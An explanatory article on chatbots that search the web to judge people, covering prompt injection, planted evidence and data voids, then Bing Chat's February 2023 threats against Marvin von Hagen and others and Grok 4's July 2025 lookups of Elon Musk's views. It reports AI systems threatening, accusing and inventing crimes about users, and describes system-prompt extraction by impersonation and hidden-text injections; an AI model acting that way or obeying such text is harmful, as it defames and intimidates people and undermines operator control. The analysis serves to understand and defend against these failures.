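# Language models that search the web to judge people: profiling, manipulation and the record so far

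## How a chatbot searches the web and arrives at a judgement of a person

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. On its own, it can draw only on what it learned from its training text. A search-enabled chatbot is a language model that can also query a search engine during a conversation and read the results before it answers. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as search, a browser, code or email. The operator is the person or company that sets up and runs either kind of system. Either can look up a named person partway through a task and treat what it finds as grounds for trusting, distrusting or opposing that person.

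Searching the web through a chatbot is now common. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says the chatbot's search-like queries amount to about a fifth of Google's volume. Southern's (2026) *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* reports that this figure counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web. OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, but it lists people among the things users increasingly look up. In the European Union, ChatGPT search averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

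Estimates of how often chatbots search the web vary widely. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected the chat histories of 613 volunteers. Search occurred in about 6% of exchanges on ChatGPT and Grok, 5% on DeepSeek and 3% on Claude. These are averages over histories that in some cases go back years, and the share was rising on all four. The marketing-software firm Semrush found that ChatGPT searched for 34.5% of queries and that the share was falling, as reported in Search Engine Land's *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google*. The samples and methods differ, so neither estimate is conclusive.

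### From the question to the query

Suppose a homeowner has a quote from a roofer who wants a deposit. She gives a chatbot his name and town and asks, "Can I trust this person?"

The model first decides whether to search at all, guided by the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before the user's messages. Models differ widely in how often they search. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models, GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Instructions explain part of the gap. When the researchers gave OpenAI's older o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat. The researchers had removed every prompt containing personal information, so these counts don't show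 how often the same models search when the question is about a private individual.

A chatbot can get a person wrong whether or not it searches. Without a search, it relies on its training data, which probably contains nothing about a local roofer, but searching exposes it to any errors on the web. Searching also doesn't reliably make answers more accurate. On a five-point scale for factual accuracy, search raised GPT-5.3-chat's score from 2.81 to 3.50 on the prompts where it chose to search, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 3.41 to 3.29. Claude's small drop deserves little weight, because another model graded the answers and its accuracy scores were within a point of the human graders' scores only two-thirds of the time.

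The model then writes the search query, usually rewording the user's question. On ChatGPT and Claude, Amani and colleagues traced the words of the first query mainly to the conversation history, and later queries tended to add dates, places and names. Using the history helps if the homeowner has mentioned the town. But if she has mentioned that a builder cheated her neighbour last year, the query may pair the roofer's name with "scam" or "complaints" and skew the results towards complaints. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) describes how a query that already contains a suspicion can bring up manipulative pages when no reliable source has addressed that suspicion.

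### What comes back

The search engine ranks the matching pages and returns a short list of the top ones. In the donated histories, each query returned about 14 addresses on ChatGPT, 9 on Claude and Grok, and 5 on DeepSeek. The results also depend on whose search engine the chatbot uses. Reddit and YouTube dominate the results on ChatGPT and Grok but are not among the leading domains on Claude, and DeepSeek often returns pages from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. An angry Reddit thread about the roofer could therefore determine one chatbot's judgement of him and never appear in another's search results.

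Two errors can occur at the ranking step. One is mistaken identity, in which true facts about one person are attached to another with the same or a similar name. If a different roofer with the same name lost a court case two counties away, a report of that case may well rank first. The other error comes from a data void, a query for which few reliable pages exist, so one new page can dominate the results. Most private people's names are probably data voids. A search for a politician returns thousands of competing pages, but a search for the roofer may return only a business listing, a football club newsletter and something posted about him last week.

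Software then extracts text from the pages. According to *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a model typically receives each result's address, title, snippet (the line or two of summary under a search result) and, where available, the text of the page. In the paper's test system, about 30% of the ordinary results came with only a snippet, because of paywalls and blocks on automated reading. This is a serious gap when the question is about someone's character, because a snippet may mention that police charged a local roofer with fraud when the last paragraph of the article reports that the court threw the case out. Extraction can also pick up text in a page's code that a browser never displays.

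### One stream of text

The extracted text goes into the context window, which is all the text the model reads at once: instructions, conversation and retrieved pages. Software first splits this text into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens x₁, x₂, … xₙ, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, … xₙ). The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In the roofer's case, the sequence would start with the operator's instructions, followed by the homeowner's question, the search results and the first words of the reply.

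Nothing in that calculation makes the operator's words commands and a web page data. Ordinary database software can keep the two apart, because a programmer can pass a user's input to the database in a form that it will never execute. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model has no equivalent. Developers do tag the parts of the sequence that come from the system prompt, the user and the tools, and they train models to give a web page less authority than a user. But the tags are tokens too, and training makes a model likely to respect them without guaranteeing that it will. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*,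 Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured models' internal activity and found that a passage's style can influence a model's representation of who is speaking more than its tag does.

Some researchers hope to train models to separate instructions from data. *LLMON* (2026), for example, proposes a markup language for teaching a model which spans of text are which. Even if a model separated them perfectly, a web page's content could still influence its answer, because a model has to be influenced by a page to summarise it.

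Training adjusts a model's billions of numerical weights using an enormous body of text that ends at a cutoff date. The weights blend many pages, usually with no record of which page contributed what, and a name that appeared only a few times may leave almost no trace. When the model searches the web, it receives the retrieved text word for word, with an address that a reader can check. That text may be only an hour old and can come from a single author. A false post about the roofer published this morning can therefore supply most of the text that a model trained last year retrieves about him this afternoon. Once the post disappears from the search index, new searches stop returning it, while an error in the weights lasts until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

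### From summary to verdict

The model writes its answer by mixing what it retrieved with what it learned in training, and the reader cannot easily tell the two apart. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and checked each one against the pages. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in pages that the model had retrieved but not cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any retrieved page and probably came from training. These unsupported claims scored worst for accuracy, at 2.84 out of 5 on ChatGPT, compared with 3.47 for claims with a supporting citation right beside them. A summary can also drop a qualifier ("alleged", "a man of the same name") or merge two people into one. It also hides how little evidence there was, whereas a results page would show the homeowner that there were only three links, one of them to a site she had never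 heard of.

To answer "Can I trust this person?", the model has to do more than summarize. It has to infer what the roofer is like from what the pages report. That means deciding how much one bad review should count against twenty years of jobs that nobody reviewed, and whether an empty set of results is reassuring or suspicious. Models differ on such questions. In a side test on software add-ons, Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a legitimate product family in eight of ten cases that involved no manipulation, while two OpenAI models accepted nearly all the fabricated add-ons they were shown. The test involved software rather than people, but it shows that the threshold for suspicion depends on the model as well as the evidence.

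The next step depends on the model's tools. A chatbot only gives the homeowner its verdict, and she still decides whether to pay the deposit. An agent handling her email could turn the roofer down, warn her neighbours or post a review before she has read the verdict. It could also keep searching and build a profile, a collection of stated and inferred facts about one person from separate sources. Starting from an anonymous complaint, it could attempt re-identification, which means working out who is behind an anonymous or pseudonymous account. An early mistake can affect all of these steps. If the agent picked the wrong roofer in its first search, every later query about "his" court case adds detail to the profile without making it more accurate.

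### Three failures

The homeowner may receive the same wrong verdict, that the roofer is a crook, for three quite different reasons.

The model may have followed instructions that someone placed in a web page or other outside material, a technique called indirect prompt injection. A competitor might hide a line on a trade directory telling any AI system to describe the roofer as dishonest. Hidden instructions can also favour the person being judged, as in David C's example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV ordering the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. How often this works varies greatly with the model and the attack.

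Or the model may have relied on a false page. The competitor might publish invented customer complaints on several sites. This is planted evidence, meaning false or slanted statements published so that a model will find them in a search and repeat them as true. It contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for commands won't detect it. Chen and colleagues found that hidden instructions rarely influenced the models they tested, while several fabricated sources making consistent claims often did. A page can also be false without malice, because newspapers and directories make honest mistakes.

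The remaining possibility is that every page was accurate and the model misjudged the man. The roofer may have gone bankrupt in 2014 and started trading under a new company name, and the model read that as a pattern of fraud. Mistaken identity is another case, because the report of the court case is accurate but about someone else. Another, arguably, is from February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat looked up Marvin von Hagen, found that he had published its confidential rules, and treated him as a threat.

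These failures need different remedies. Separating instructions from data would stop the hidden command but not the fake complaints. Checking sources might expose the complaints, but it would confirm the bankruptcy. A model can also invent an accusation that appears on no page, in which case the error comes entirely from the model.

### Base rates

Suppose now that the system is fairly accurate. It can still be wrong about most of the people it flags, if the thing it looks for is rare. The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements. Say that 0.1% of people are hostile, in the sense of intending to cheat or harm the user, and that the system flags 90% of these and 5% of everyone else. Out of a million people, 1,000 are hostile and the system flags 900 of them. It also flags 49,950 of the other 999,000. The share of flagged people who are hostile is therefore

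0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.04995) ≈ 1.8%

or about one in 56. In general, if p is the share of people who are hostile, s the share of hostile people the system flags, and f the share of everyone else it flags, then Bayes' theorem gives

P(hostile | flagged) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

With p at 0.1%, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half the flags to be right. Extra searching can raise f. If each query had an independent 5% chance of turning up something damning about an innocent person, and one hit were enough for a flag, three queries, roughly the average ChatGPT makes when it searches, would raise f to about 14%.

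A fair objection to this example is that people seldom ask about strangers at random. The homeowner may have asked because the roofer wanted cash up front. If 5% of the people looked up for such reasons are hostile, 49% of those the same system flags will be hostile. But the low base rate still applies fully to an agent that looks up everyone who writes to its user.

The formula also assumes that s and f are fixed, but an adversary who can publish pages can raise both for chosen targets. Let a be the chance that planted pages cause a flag on a target who would otherwise not have been flagged. The flagging rates for targets become s + (1 − s)a for those who are hostile and f + (1 − f)a for those who are not. If a is one half, these rates are 95% and 52.5%, so a flag is only 1.8 times as likely for a hostile target as for any other, down from 18 times. The chance that a flagged target is hostile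 drops to about 0.18%. As a approaches 1, it falls to the base rate of 0.1%, and a reader can infer from the flag only that somebody wanted the target flagged. The chance is lower still if the adversary targets people known to be honest, such as a rival or a critic.

Hostile people can lower s, the share of them who get flagged, by publishing flattering pages about themselves. If that cut s to 30% overall, only 0.6% of flagged people would be hostile, even if nobody attacked an innocent person. A test on randomly chosen names could miss targeted attacks altogether, because they affect very few people. These attacks are also easiest against people with little written about them. In the data-void experiments of Guerra and colleagues, one planted page was sometimes enough to get into the answer.

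## Bing Chat looks up the people who published its rules, February 2023

Microsoft launched Bing Chat on 7 February 2023 as a limited preview with a waiting list. It connected a language model from OpenAI to Microsoft's search engine, so it could answer from pages that were only hours old. ChatGPT could not do this at the time, and its knowledge stopped in 2021. Bing Chat could therefore read what people were writing about it, and within a week it had called one of those people a threat.

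### The rules become public

On 8 February Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got Bing Chat to print its system prompt. He typed the instruction himself, so this was direct prompt injection, not the indirect kind that arrives in a web page. The prompt included the chatbot's codename, Sydney, and an instruction to keep that name secret. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Munich, extracted much the same text and posted it on Twitter on 9 February. Willison (2023) writes in *Bing* that von Hagen got the text by claiming to be an OpenAI developer and asking for the full document.

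The rules required the chatbot to search whenever results might help, up to three times per turn, and to assume nothing beyond what the results contained. It had to refuse any request to reveal or change its rules, which were "confidential and permanent". The rules also described its actions as "limited to the chat box".

Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, told The Verge on 14 February that Liu's method worked and that the rules were genuine. A manager on the Bing team later denied that the circulating text was the real prompt. The writer Gwern Branwen collected that denial and others in a comment on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a February 2023 post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Branwen first called the leaks fake, but later said they were neither wholly real nor complete. Several people got nearly the same wording by different methods,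 so the main rules are probably authentic.

### Two searches and a verdict

Five days after posting the rules, von Hagen was joking with friends about what AI systems probably thought of each of them, according to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023). He told Bing Chat his name and asked what it knew about him and what it honestly thought of him. He then asked which was more important, protecting its rules from manipulation by him or not harming him.

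The screen showed two search queries, "Marvin von Hagen" and "Bing Chat". The answer began with a short biography that listed his university and a technology-management centre in Munich where he studied, TUM Boring (the student tunnelling team he had co-founded), and his Twitter account with 503 followers. It also said he had recently tweeted the chatbot's rules. It then described him as curious and intelligent, but also as "a potential threat to my integrity and safety" who seemed to have hacked the system and might have malicious intentions. According to the answer, the rules were more important than not harming him. It said the chatbot would not harm him "unless you harm me first", and that another attempt would be reported to the authorities.

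Bing Chat was right that von Hagen had obtained its rules by prompt injection and published them. Its mistake was to infer malice from those facts. Nothing in the tweet supported that inference, and the chatbot's own rule against assumptions should have prevented it. His name was probably a data void, which would have let one recent tweet make up much of what the search returned. Nobody outside Microsoft can check this, because the interface displayed the queries but not the text that came back.

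Much of the answer also reads like the rules. Right after promising not to harm him, Bing Chat paraphrases its policy on harmful requests, which is to perform the task with a disclaimer, summarise the results harmlessly, or do something similar but harmless. The most quoted threat of the episode may therefore be partly a garbled content policy. Von Hagen had also asked Bing Chat to choose between its rules and his safety, so he introduced the conflict that it resolved in favour of the rules.

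The chatbot gave him a similar answer more than once. BGR quotes a second screenshot, in which the chatbot again put its rules first but added that it did not want to harm him. In the same answer, it misdated the leaked document to 2022. On Twitter, marvinvonhagen (2023) quoted another line about a choice between his survival and the chatbot's: "I would probably choose my own".

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, ran something close to a control. He asked Bing Chat what it knew about Marvin von Hagen, in the third person and without mentioning harm. The chatbot found the tweet about its rules. When Thompson asked whether this bothered it, it said no and praised von Hagen's curiosity, and when he pressed it, it said it found no evidence of malicious intent. It produced a text about revenge only after Thompson told it to pretend that the rules did not apply, and software deleted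 that text before he could take a screenshot. The exchange shows that the tweet alone was not enough to produce the accusation, although this was one user's attempt on a product that Microsoft was changing daily, and a language model's answers vary from run to run.

A harsher exchange with von Hagen circulated a few days later. Fox Business' *Microsoft AI chatbot threatens to expose personal info* reports that when the conversation turned to shutting the chatbot down, it expressed doubt that he had the skills. He answered that it was bluffing. The chatbot then threatened to report his IP address and location, and to expose his personal information. NDTV quotes it as adding that it could "ruin your chances of getting a job or a degree". In a 19 February tweet reproduced by 91mobiles, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord described the chatbot as looking through von Hagen's tweets before it threatened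 him. A search therefore probably played a part here too, but so did von Hagen's taunting.

### The other exchanges

On 13 February a Reddit user called mirobin described how Bing Chat became hostile after reading an Ars Technica article about Liu's attack. Ars Technica tried the same thing and published its confirmation the next day under the headline "AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article" (Willison, 2024, *Notes from Bing Chat*). The chatbot later called Benj Edwards, the reporter who had written about it, "the culprit and the enemy" (Dupré, *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist*). The retrieved text clearly affected the chatbot's behaviour, although the user had chosen the page.

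A Twitter user gave Bing Chat the address of Willison's post about its behaviour, and the screen showed a search for that address. The chatbot replied that the post was a fictional story Willison had made up for entertainment. In both cases it read a broadly accurate report about itself and accused the writer of inventing it.

The longest string of accusations against named people came in a session that Tom's Hardware published. The reporter asked Bing Chat who had harmed it and what it wanted to do about that, and it named Liu and von Hagen. When he asked what it would like to do to Liu, it displayed a reply along the lines of "I'll make him regret it", but the reply vanished before he could capture it, so he quoted it from memory. In a later answer, the chatbot wrote that it would do nothing to the two men, but that they should apologise.

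The reporter does not mention Bing Chat displaying any search queries for the two names. But the model's training ended long before either student had anything to do with Bing Chat, so the names almost certainly came from the web unless he typed them himself, which nothing in his account suggests.

Bing Chat misused sources more clearly elsewhere in the same session. It called Ars Technica unreliable and linked to the outlet's page at Ad Fontes Media, which rates news outlets, but that page rated Ars Technica as reliable. It also cited Ad Fontes against the New York Times, which had a score of 42.47 on a scale where anything above 40 counts as good. It accepted that ZDNet had high ratings but rejected it because it had reported the prompt injection. The links show that the chatbot was retrieving pages, but here its conclusions contradicted them.

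The evidence that Bing Chat searched for the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien is much weaker. The agency's report, which NBC DFW published as *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, describes a long conversation on 15 February. The chatbot complained about earlier coverage of its mistakes, denied making them and threatened to expose O'Brien. It compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s. Allyn (2023), in *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired*, adds that the insults began after O'Brien asked whether Microsoft should shut the chatbot down. The complaints about coverage may have come from a search or from O'Brien's own questions about that coverage. Neither report mentions a web page as the source of the murder claim, which the model most likely invented.

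Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted a screen recording in which Bing Chat threatened him and then deleted the message. The threats included "I can expose you, I can ruin you". Nothing in the published accounts indicates that the chatbot had looked him up, so his case is very weak evidence about web search, though it is often listed beside von Hagen's.

### How good the record is

Most of this evidence consists of screenshots, which are easy to fake. Hubinger, who collected many of them, could not be certain that all were real but was fairly sure they were, because they shared the same odd failures and a repetitive style that a forger would struggle to imitate. Willison reached the same view of the strangest ones. Firmer evidence comes from O'Brien and the Tom's Hardware reporter, who described their own sessions, from Lazar, who recorded his screen, and from Ars Technica, which repeated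 mirobin's experiment. Microsoft acknowledged that the chatbot sometimes answered in a style the company had not intended, and did not call the exchanges fabricated.

Thompson found that copying other people's prompts never seemed to work, and he got hostile replies from Bing Chat only by following up in new ways. The Tom's Hardware reporter got his without any prompt injection, although he tried one known trick, which failed.

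It is unknown how often Bing Chat gave such answers. Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi told NPR that the published cases were a handful out of many thousands. About a million people had access at the time. People who asked about themselves and got a dull, accurate biography had no reason to post it, but others could have received hostile answers and kept them private. Microsoft released no count of either kind of answer.

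The chatbot could not have reported von Hagen to anyone or carried out its other threats, because its only tool was search. Microsoft noted in its review of the first week that testers were asking for features the product lacked, such as sending email and booking flights. Von Hagen told Time that he did not feel at personal risk. The threats may not have reflected any aim, because a model can produce a threatening sentence without working out how to act on it. But this is reassuring only if the model lacks the tools to act. An agent with an email account bases its next step on the text it has already written, so a threat in that text could become a plan.

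### Why the answers turned hostile

In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post of 15 February, Microsoft blamed long conversations, writing that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. It added that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person asking. According to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, the technical problem was that the model in long chats sometimes could not tell its own answers, the search results and the user's questions apart, and Microsoft later added tags to mark who had written what. The explanation fits Thompson's two hours of probing and the two-hour session in which the chatbot declared its love for Kevin Roose of the New York Times, whose article later influenced what other chatbots wrote about him.

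The length of the conversation does not explain Bing Chat's accusation against von Hagen, which was most likely its first reply. The answer that Willison reproduced opens with "Hello, this is Bing", and the leaked rules reserved that introduction for the beginning of a conversation. The Associated Press also found Bing Chat defensive after only a handful of questions. The reply to von Hagen repeats the rules at length, so they must still have been in the context window or have been retrieved by the search. Willison's suggestion that long chats might have pushed the rules out of the context window therefore does not fit this case.

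The point about tone is better supported, since von Hagen, O'Brien and the Tom's Hardware reporter had all raised harm or shutdown themselves. But a question about shutdown is much milder than a comparison to Hitler.

The hostility also began before the leak. Mollman (2023) reports in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* that Sydney had rattled users months before the launch. One user complained on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022, during a test in India, and Mollman's headline quotes the reply that user reported. Sydney's rules had not been published at that point, and the press had not covered it.

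Branwen attributed Bing Chat's behavior to its training. ChatGPT had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. Branwen argued that Microsoft had instead taken an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, and hurriedly trained it to imitate sample dialogues. A model trained this way learns what a helpful conversation looks like, but it isn't penalized for departing from one. Once a chat drifts away from the examples, the model continues it as it would any quarrel on the internet. Each hostile sentence becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next, so the quarrel tends to escalate.

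Branwen had several reasons to think Bing Chat had not been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). ChatGPT had come out only ten weeks before Bing Chat, which left little time to build a feedback system for a new model. Sarah Bird, who led responsible-AI engineering for Bing Chat at Microsoft, publicly described its safety work in detail, including filters and labelled examples, but never mentioned RLHF. The chatbot also repeated itself in a way typical of models trained without it.

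Microsoft confirmed part of this when OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, disclosing that Bing had been running on an early version of the model. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing the chatbot without more training. The claim that Bing's model lacked RLHF is still an inference, although Branwen calls it confirmed in his edited comment. It rests on Bird's silence and on a tweet of 1 March in which a Microsoft manager mentioned "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", which could mean that Microsoft had been using both kinds all along.

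Other accounts of the training are possible. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, told the Associated Press that Microsoft had removed guardrails that ChatGPT had, whereas in Branwen's account Bing Chat never had them. Hubinger raised the possibility that such behaviour is harder to train out of larger models. A commenter under his post suggested that Microsoft had deliberately trained the chatbot to be firm with people who tried to manipulate it, and that it had become firm with everyone else too. Branwen replied that nobody outside Microsoft knew what it had deliberately trained the chatbot to do.

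Branwen also thought web search contributed, because every search put strangers' text into the prompt, including reports of Sydney's outbursts. He expected a feedback loop in which the chatbot's reputation would shape its behaviour, an idea that came up again with later chatbots. The February cases support only part of this. Without search, the chatbot would not have known who von Hagen was or connected him to a tweet from the previous week. But Thompson found, to his disappointment, that a search usually returned the conversation to a neutral tone. Two of the ugliest exchanges, O'Brien's and Lazar's, show no clear sign that the chatbot searched for information about them. The best reading is that search identified a target and gave the chatbot a grievance, but did not cause its hostility.

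A third explanation is that the behaviour came from the training text. A system with a secret name and confidential rules, confronted by the man who exposed them, is a familiar science-fiction opening, and a model trained on such stories can continue it. Willison thought the model had absorbed far too much of that fiction. Thompson quoted a Twitter user called janus, who argued that models settle into characters already present in human writing. Narayanan thought the unfiltered arguments on Reddit and 4chan were another likely influence. An essay in the AI Incident Database compares the result to improvised theatre, in which a performer accepts whatever the last line implied and builds on it.

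Imitation of fiction explains the melodramatic vocabulary well, but it cannot be the full explanation, because ChatGPT presumably learned from much of the same writing and seldom threatened anyone. No one has tested the idea by training a comparable model without the fiction, and Microsoft would not discuss what data it had used. The idea is compatible with Branwen's account, in which the model learned the script from the internet and, without feedback training, could still easily produce it. Together, the two fit the cases better than the explanation that long chats caused the behavior, but the only part that has been established is that Bing Chat ran on an early GPT-4.

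### Microsoft's limits

On 17 February, Microsoft's second post titled *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of five turns per session and fifty per day, with a turn being one question and one reply. Microsoft said that the great majority of users found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations ran to fifty or more messages. Willison noted in an update the same day that Bing Chat now refused questions about itself and ended the conversation.

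A five-turn cap would not have protected von Hagen, because his exchange took a single turn. The restriction on topics was more relevant, because the chatbot had become hostile to people mainly when the conversation was about itself. As announced, neither measure prevented it from searching for a user's name and giving an opinion of them.

Within days of setting the caps, Microsoft raised the session limit to six turns and added a counter showing users how many they had left. It also began testing a choice of tone, from "Precise" to "Creative", which it announced in *The new Bing and Edge*. The limit then rose to 15 turns, to 20 with 200 a day, and on 1 June 2023 to 30 per session and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. Some users could still bring back the Sydney persona with special prompts, and one web page, "Bring Sydney Back", did so with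 hidden text.

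## Grok looks up its owner's opinions and its own name, July 2025

In February 2023, Bing Chat searched for a user's name and called him a threat. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, instead searched for Musk when asked for its opinion on a contested question, and treated his views as a guide to its own. The user had not mentioned Musk. Within days of its release, Grok 4 also answered a question about its surname with "Hitler".

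### A one-word question

On 10 July the data scientist Jeremy Howard posted a video in which he asked Grok 4 to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The caption "Considering Elon Musk's views" appeared, and Grok answered "Israel". According to Gizmodo's *Researchers Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk's Opinions Before Answering Sensitive Questions*, Grok had consulted 29 of Musk's tweets and 35 web pages. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) adds that 54 of those 64 citations concerned Musk's views. If that count includes all the tweets, 25 of the web pages were also about Musk.

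Simon Willison, who had also written about Bing Chat, bought a subscription and got the same result on his first attempt. Grok 4 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and Willison published those steps in full in *Grok* (2025). Grok first wrote that it had no personal opinions, that the topic was controversial and that a search might help. It then searched the web for "Elon Musk stance on Israel Palestine conflict" and the social network X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)". The "from:" operator limits results to one account, so the second query could return only Musk's posts. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 tweets, and Grok answered "Israel".

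The news site TechCrunch saw Grok search for Musk's views on abortion and immigration as well. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* reports that the immigration answer included a section on how it aligned with the views of Musk, xAI's founder. Grok did not search for Musk's views when asked for the best type of mango.

*Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, an AFP report published by eNCA, describes what Grok did when asked whom it supported for mayor of New York. Grok checked the polls and then Musk's posts, which did not mention the election. It guessed at his opinion anyway, warning that a $30 minimum wage, one of Zohran Mamdani's proposals, "could conflict with Elon's vision".

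None of these reports gives a rate, and one can't be calculated from them because users chose which runs to post, as with the Bing Chat screenshots. AFP found that Grok did not cite Musk in most cases. On the Israel question, Willison knew of two other users whose runs had searched for Musk's views and one whose run had not. The reports do show that the behaviour was easy to reproduce that week, provided the question was political and asked for Grok's own view.

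### Whose view counts

Willison found no evidence that xAI had told Grok to follow Musk. He got Grok to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. For controversial questions, the prompt called for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders". This evidence is imperfect because xAI's published prompts were not a reliable guide to what it was running. Willison noted the same week that a line xAI blamed for an earlier scandal was missing from its published prompt history. But Grok repeated its prompt freely when asked, which would be unusual if xAI were hiding an instruction in it.

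Willison's best guess was that the model had information that Musk owned xAI, which had built it, so its reasoning often led to Musk when someone asked for its opinion. xAI gave nearly the same explanation on 15 July. It said the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company.

On this account, Grok selected Musk's views as its source before it read any search results. The user had asked for Grok's opinion, and Grok looked up Musk's instead. His posts were genuine and contained no instructions to Grok, so this was neither prompt injection nor planted evidence. The error was to treat one man's opinion, though accurately reported, as grounds for the answer. Musk could also change what Grok told other people by posting.

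The result of a small change in wording supports this account. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran three web searches and two searches of X. He reported no search for Musk's views in that run. Despite the one-word limit, Grok gave a long answer with a table of arguments for each side.

In the run where Grok did not look up Musk's views, by the X user wasted_alpha, it searched for posts from its own account. It found nothing recent, so it searched the web for "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict", retrieved 40 pages and answered "Palestine". Grok's answer therefore varied with whose views it looked up, but there were too few runs to rule out chance, and nobody in these reports repeated the question with search turned off.

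Grok's written steps fit xAI's explanation less well. In Willison's run, Grok wrote that it was looking at Musk's stance because of "his influence" and did not mention that he owned the company. The immigration answer, which included a section on the founder's views, points more clearly to ownership. A model's written account of why it did something can be incomplete or wrong, so the search queries are stronger evidence.

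### A surname from a meme

The other episode began late on 7 July, when xAI updated the software behind Grok's account on X, which replies to users in public. The update brought back old instructions and was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. During that time the account posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said it had removed the old code.

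Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* reports that on 13 July the prompt engineer Riley Goodside asked Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month, to return only its surname, and it answered "Hitler". xAI said in its 15 July statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, that Grok had no surname and so searched the internet, where it picked up "a viral meme where it called itself 'MechaHitler.'"

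That explanation comes only from xAI, but it is plausible. A search for Grok's surname is an extreme data void because Grok has no surname, so news about the scandal could fill the results. Goodside also demanded only a surname, which left the model no room to say where the name came from. As with the question about Israel, Grok lacked an answer and took one from outside, but this time it relied on whatever the search engine ranked highly instead of choosing an authority.

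### The fix

xAI changed the system prompt in stages. By 13 July it had added a developer's comment saying that forming preferences from the public statements of Grok's developers, Musk in particular, was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". The comment also promised "a fix to the underlying model", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

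A copy of the prompt on GitHub, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), shows further changes, including the removal of the word "stakeholders". Grok now had to assume that X users were biased, whereas the earlier version had warned only about the media. On political questions, it could ignore a user's demand for a particular format or a partisan reply. The prompt also included a statement that outside sources "cannot be trusted" on Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences, and an instruction to avoid searching when asked about them.

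On 15 July xAI announced another line requiring answers to come from "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok". xAI later added the words "even when asked" to the ban on searching about Grok's identity.

That last addition excludes accurate journalism along with the memes. A request for news reports of Grok's own misconduct is a question about its behaviour, so Grok should decline to search if it follows the rule. It would then have to rely on training data that may be older than the events.

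Outsiders have few ways to check such a fix. They can put the same questions to a chatbot before and after a change, convert the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tried this on Grok 4 with 50 pairs of prompts. The test correctly identified all 37 pairs with different prompts and all 13 with identical ones. It can reveal that a company has altered something, but someone would have to read Grok's search queries to find out whether it still looks up Musk's opinions.

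### Search as an external memory

In February 2023, Gwern Branwen had predicted something like the surname episode in his comment on Bing Chat. A language model ordinarily carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, but Branwen argued that search gives it a substitute for memory. When a user asks a chatbot about itself, the search returns articles and posts about its past behaviour, which influence the reply.

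The memory would also be distorted, because the chatbot's most alarming answers would dominate it. If retrieving reports of those answers makes the chatbot more likely to repeat them, the new answers produce more coverage for it to retrieve. Branwen thought Microsoft could not fully undo this. It could replace the model, but the right query would bring the old persona back into the new model's context window. He expected a few pages to be enough, since a model that has behaved in some way must already have been reasonably likely to do so. He soon reported that Bing Chat was retrieving his own comment, so anyone testing the theory on it might be testing a chatbot that had already retrieved the theory.

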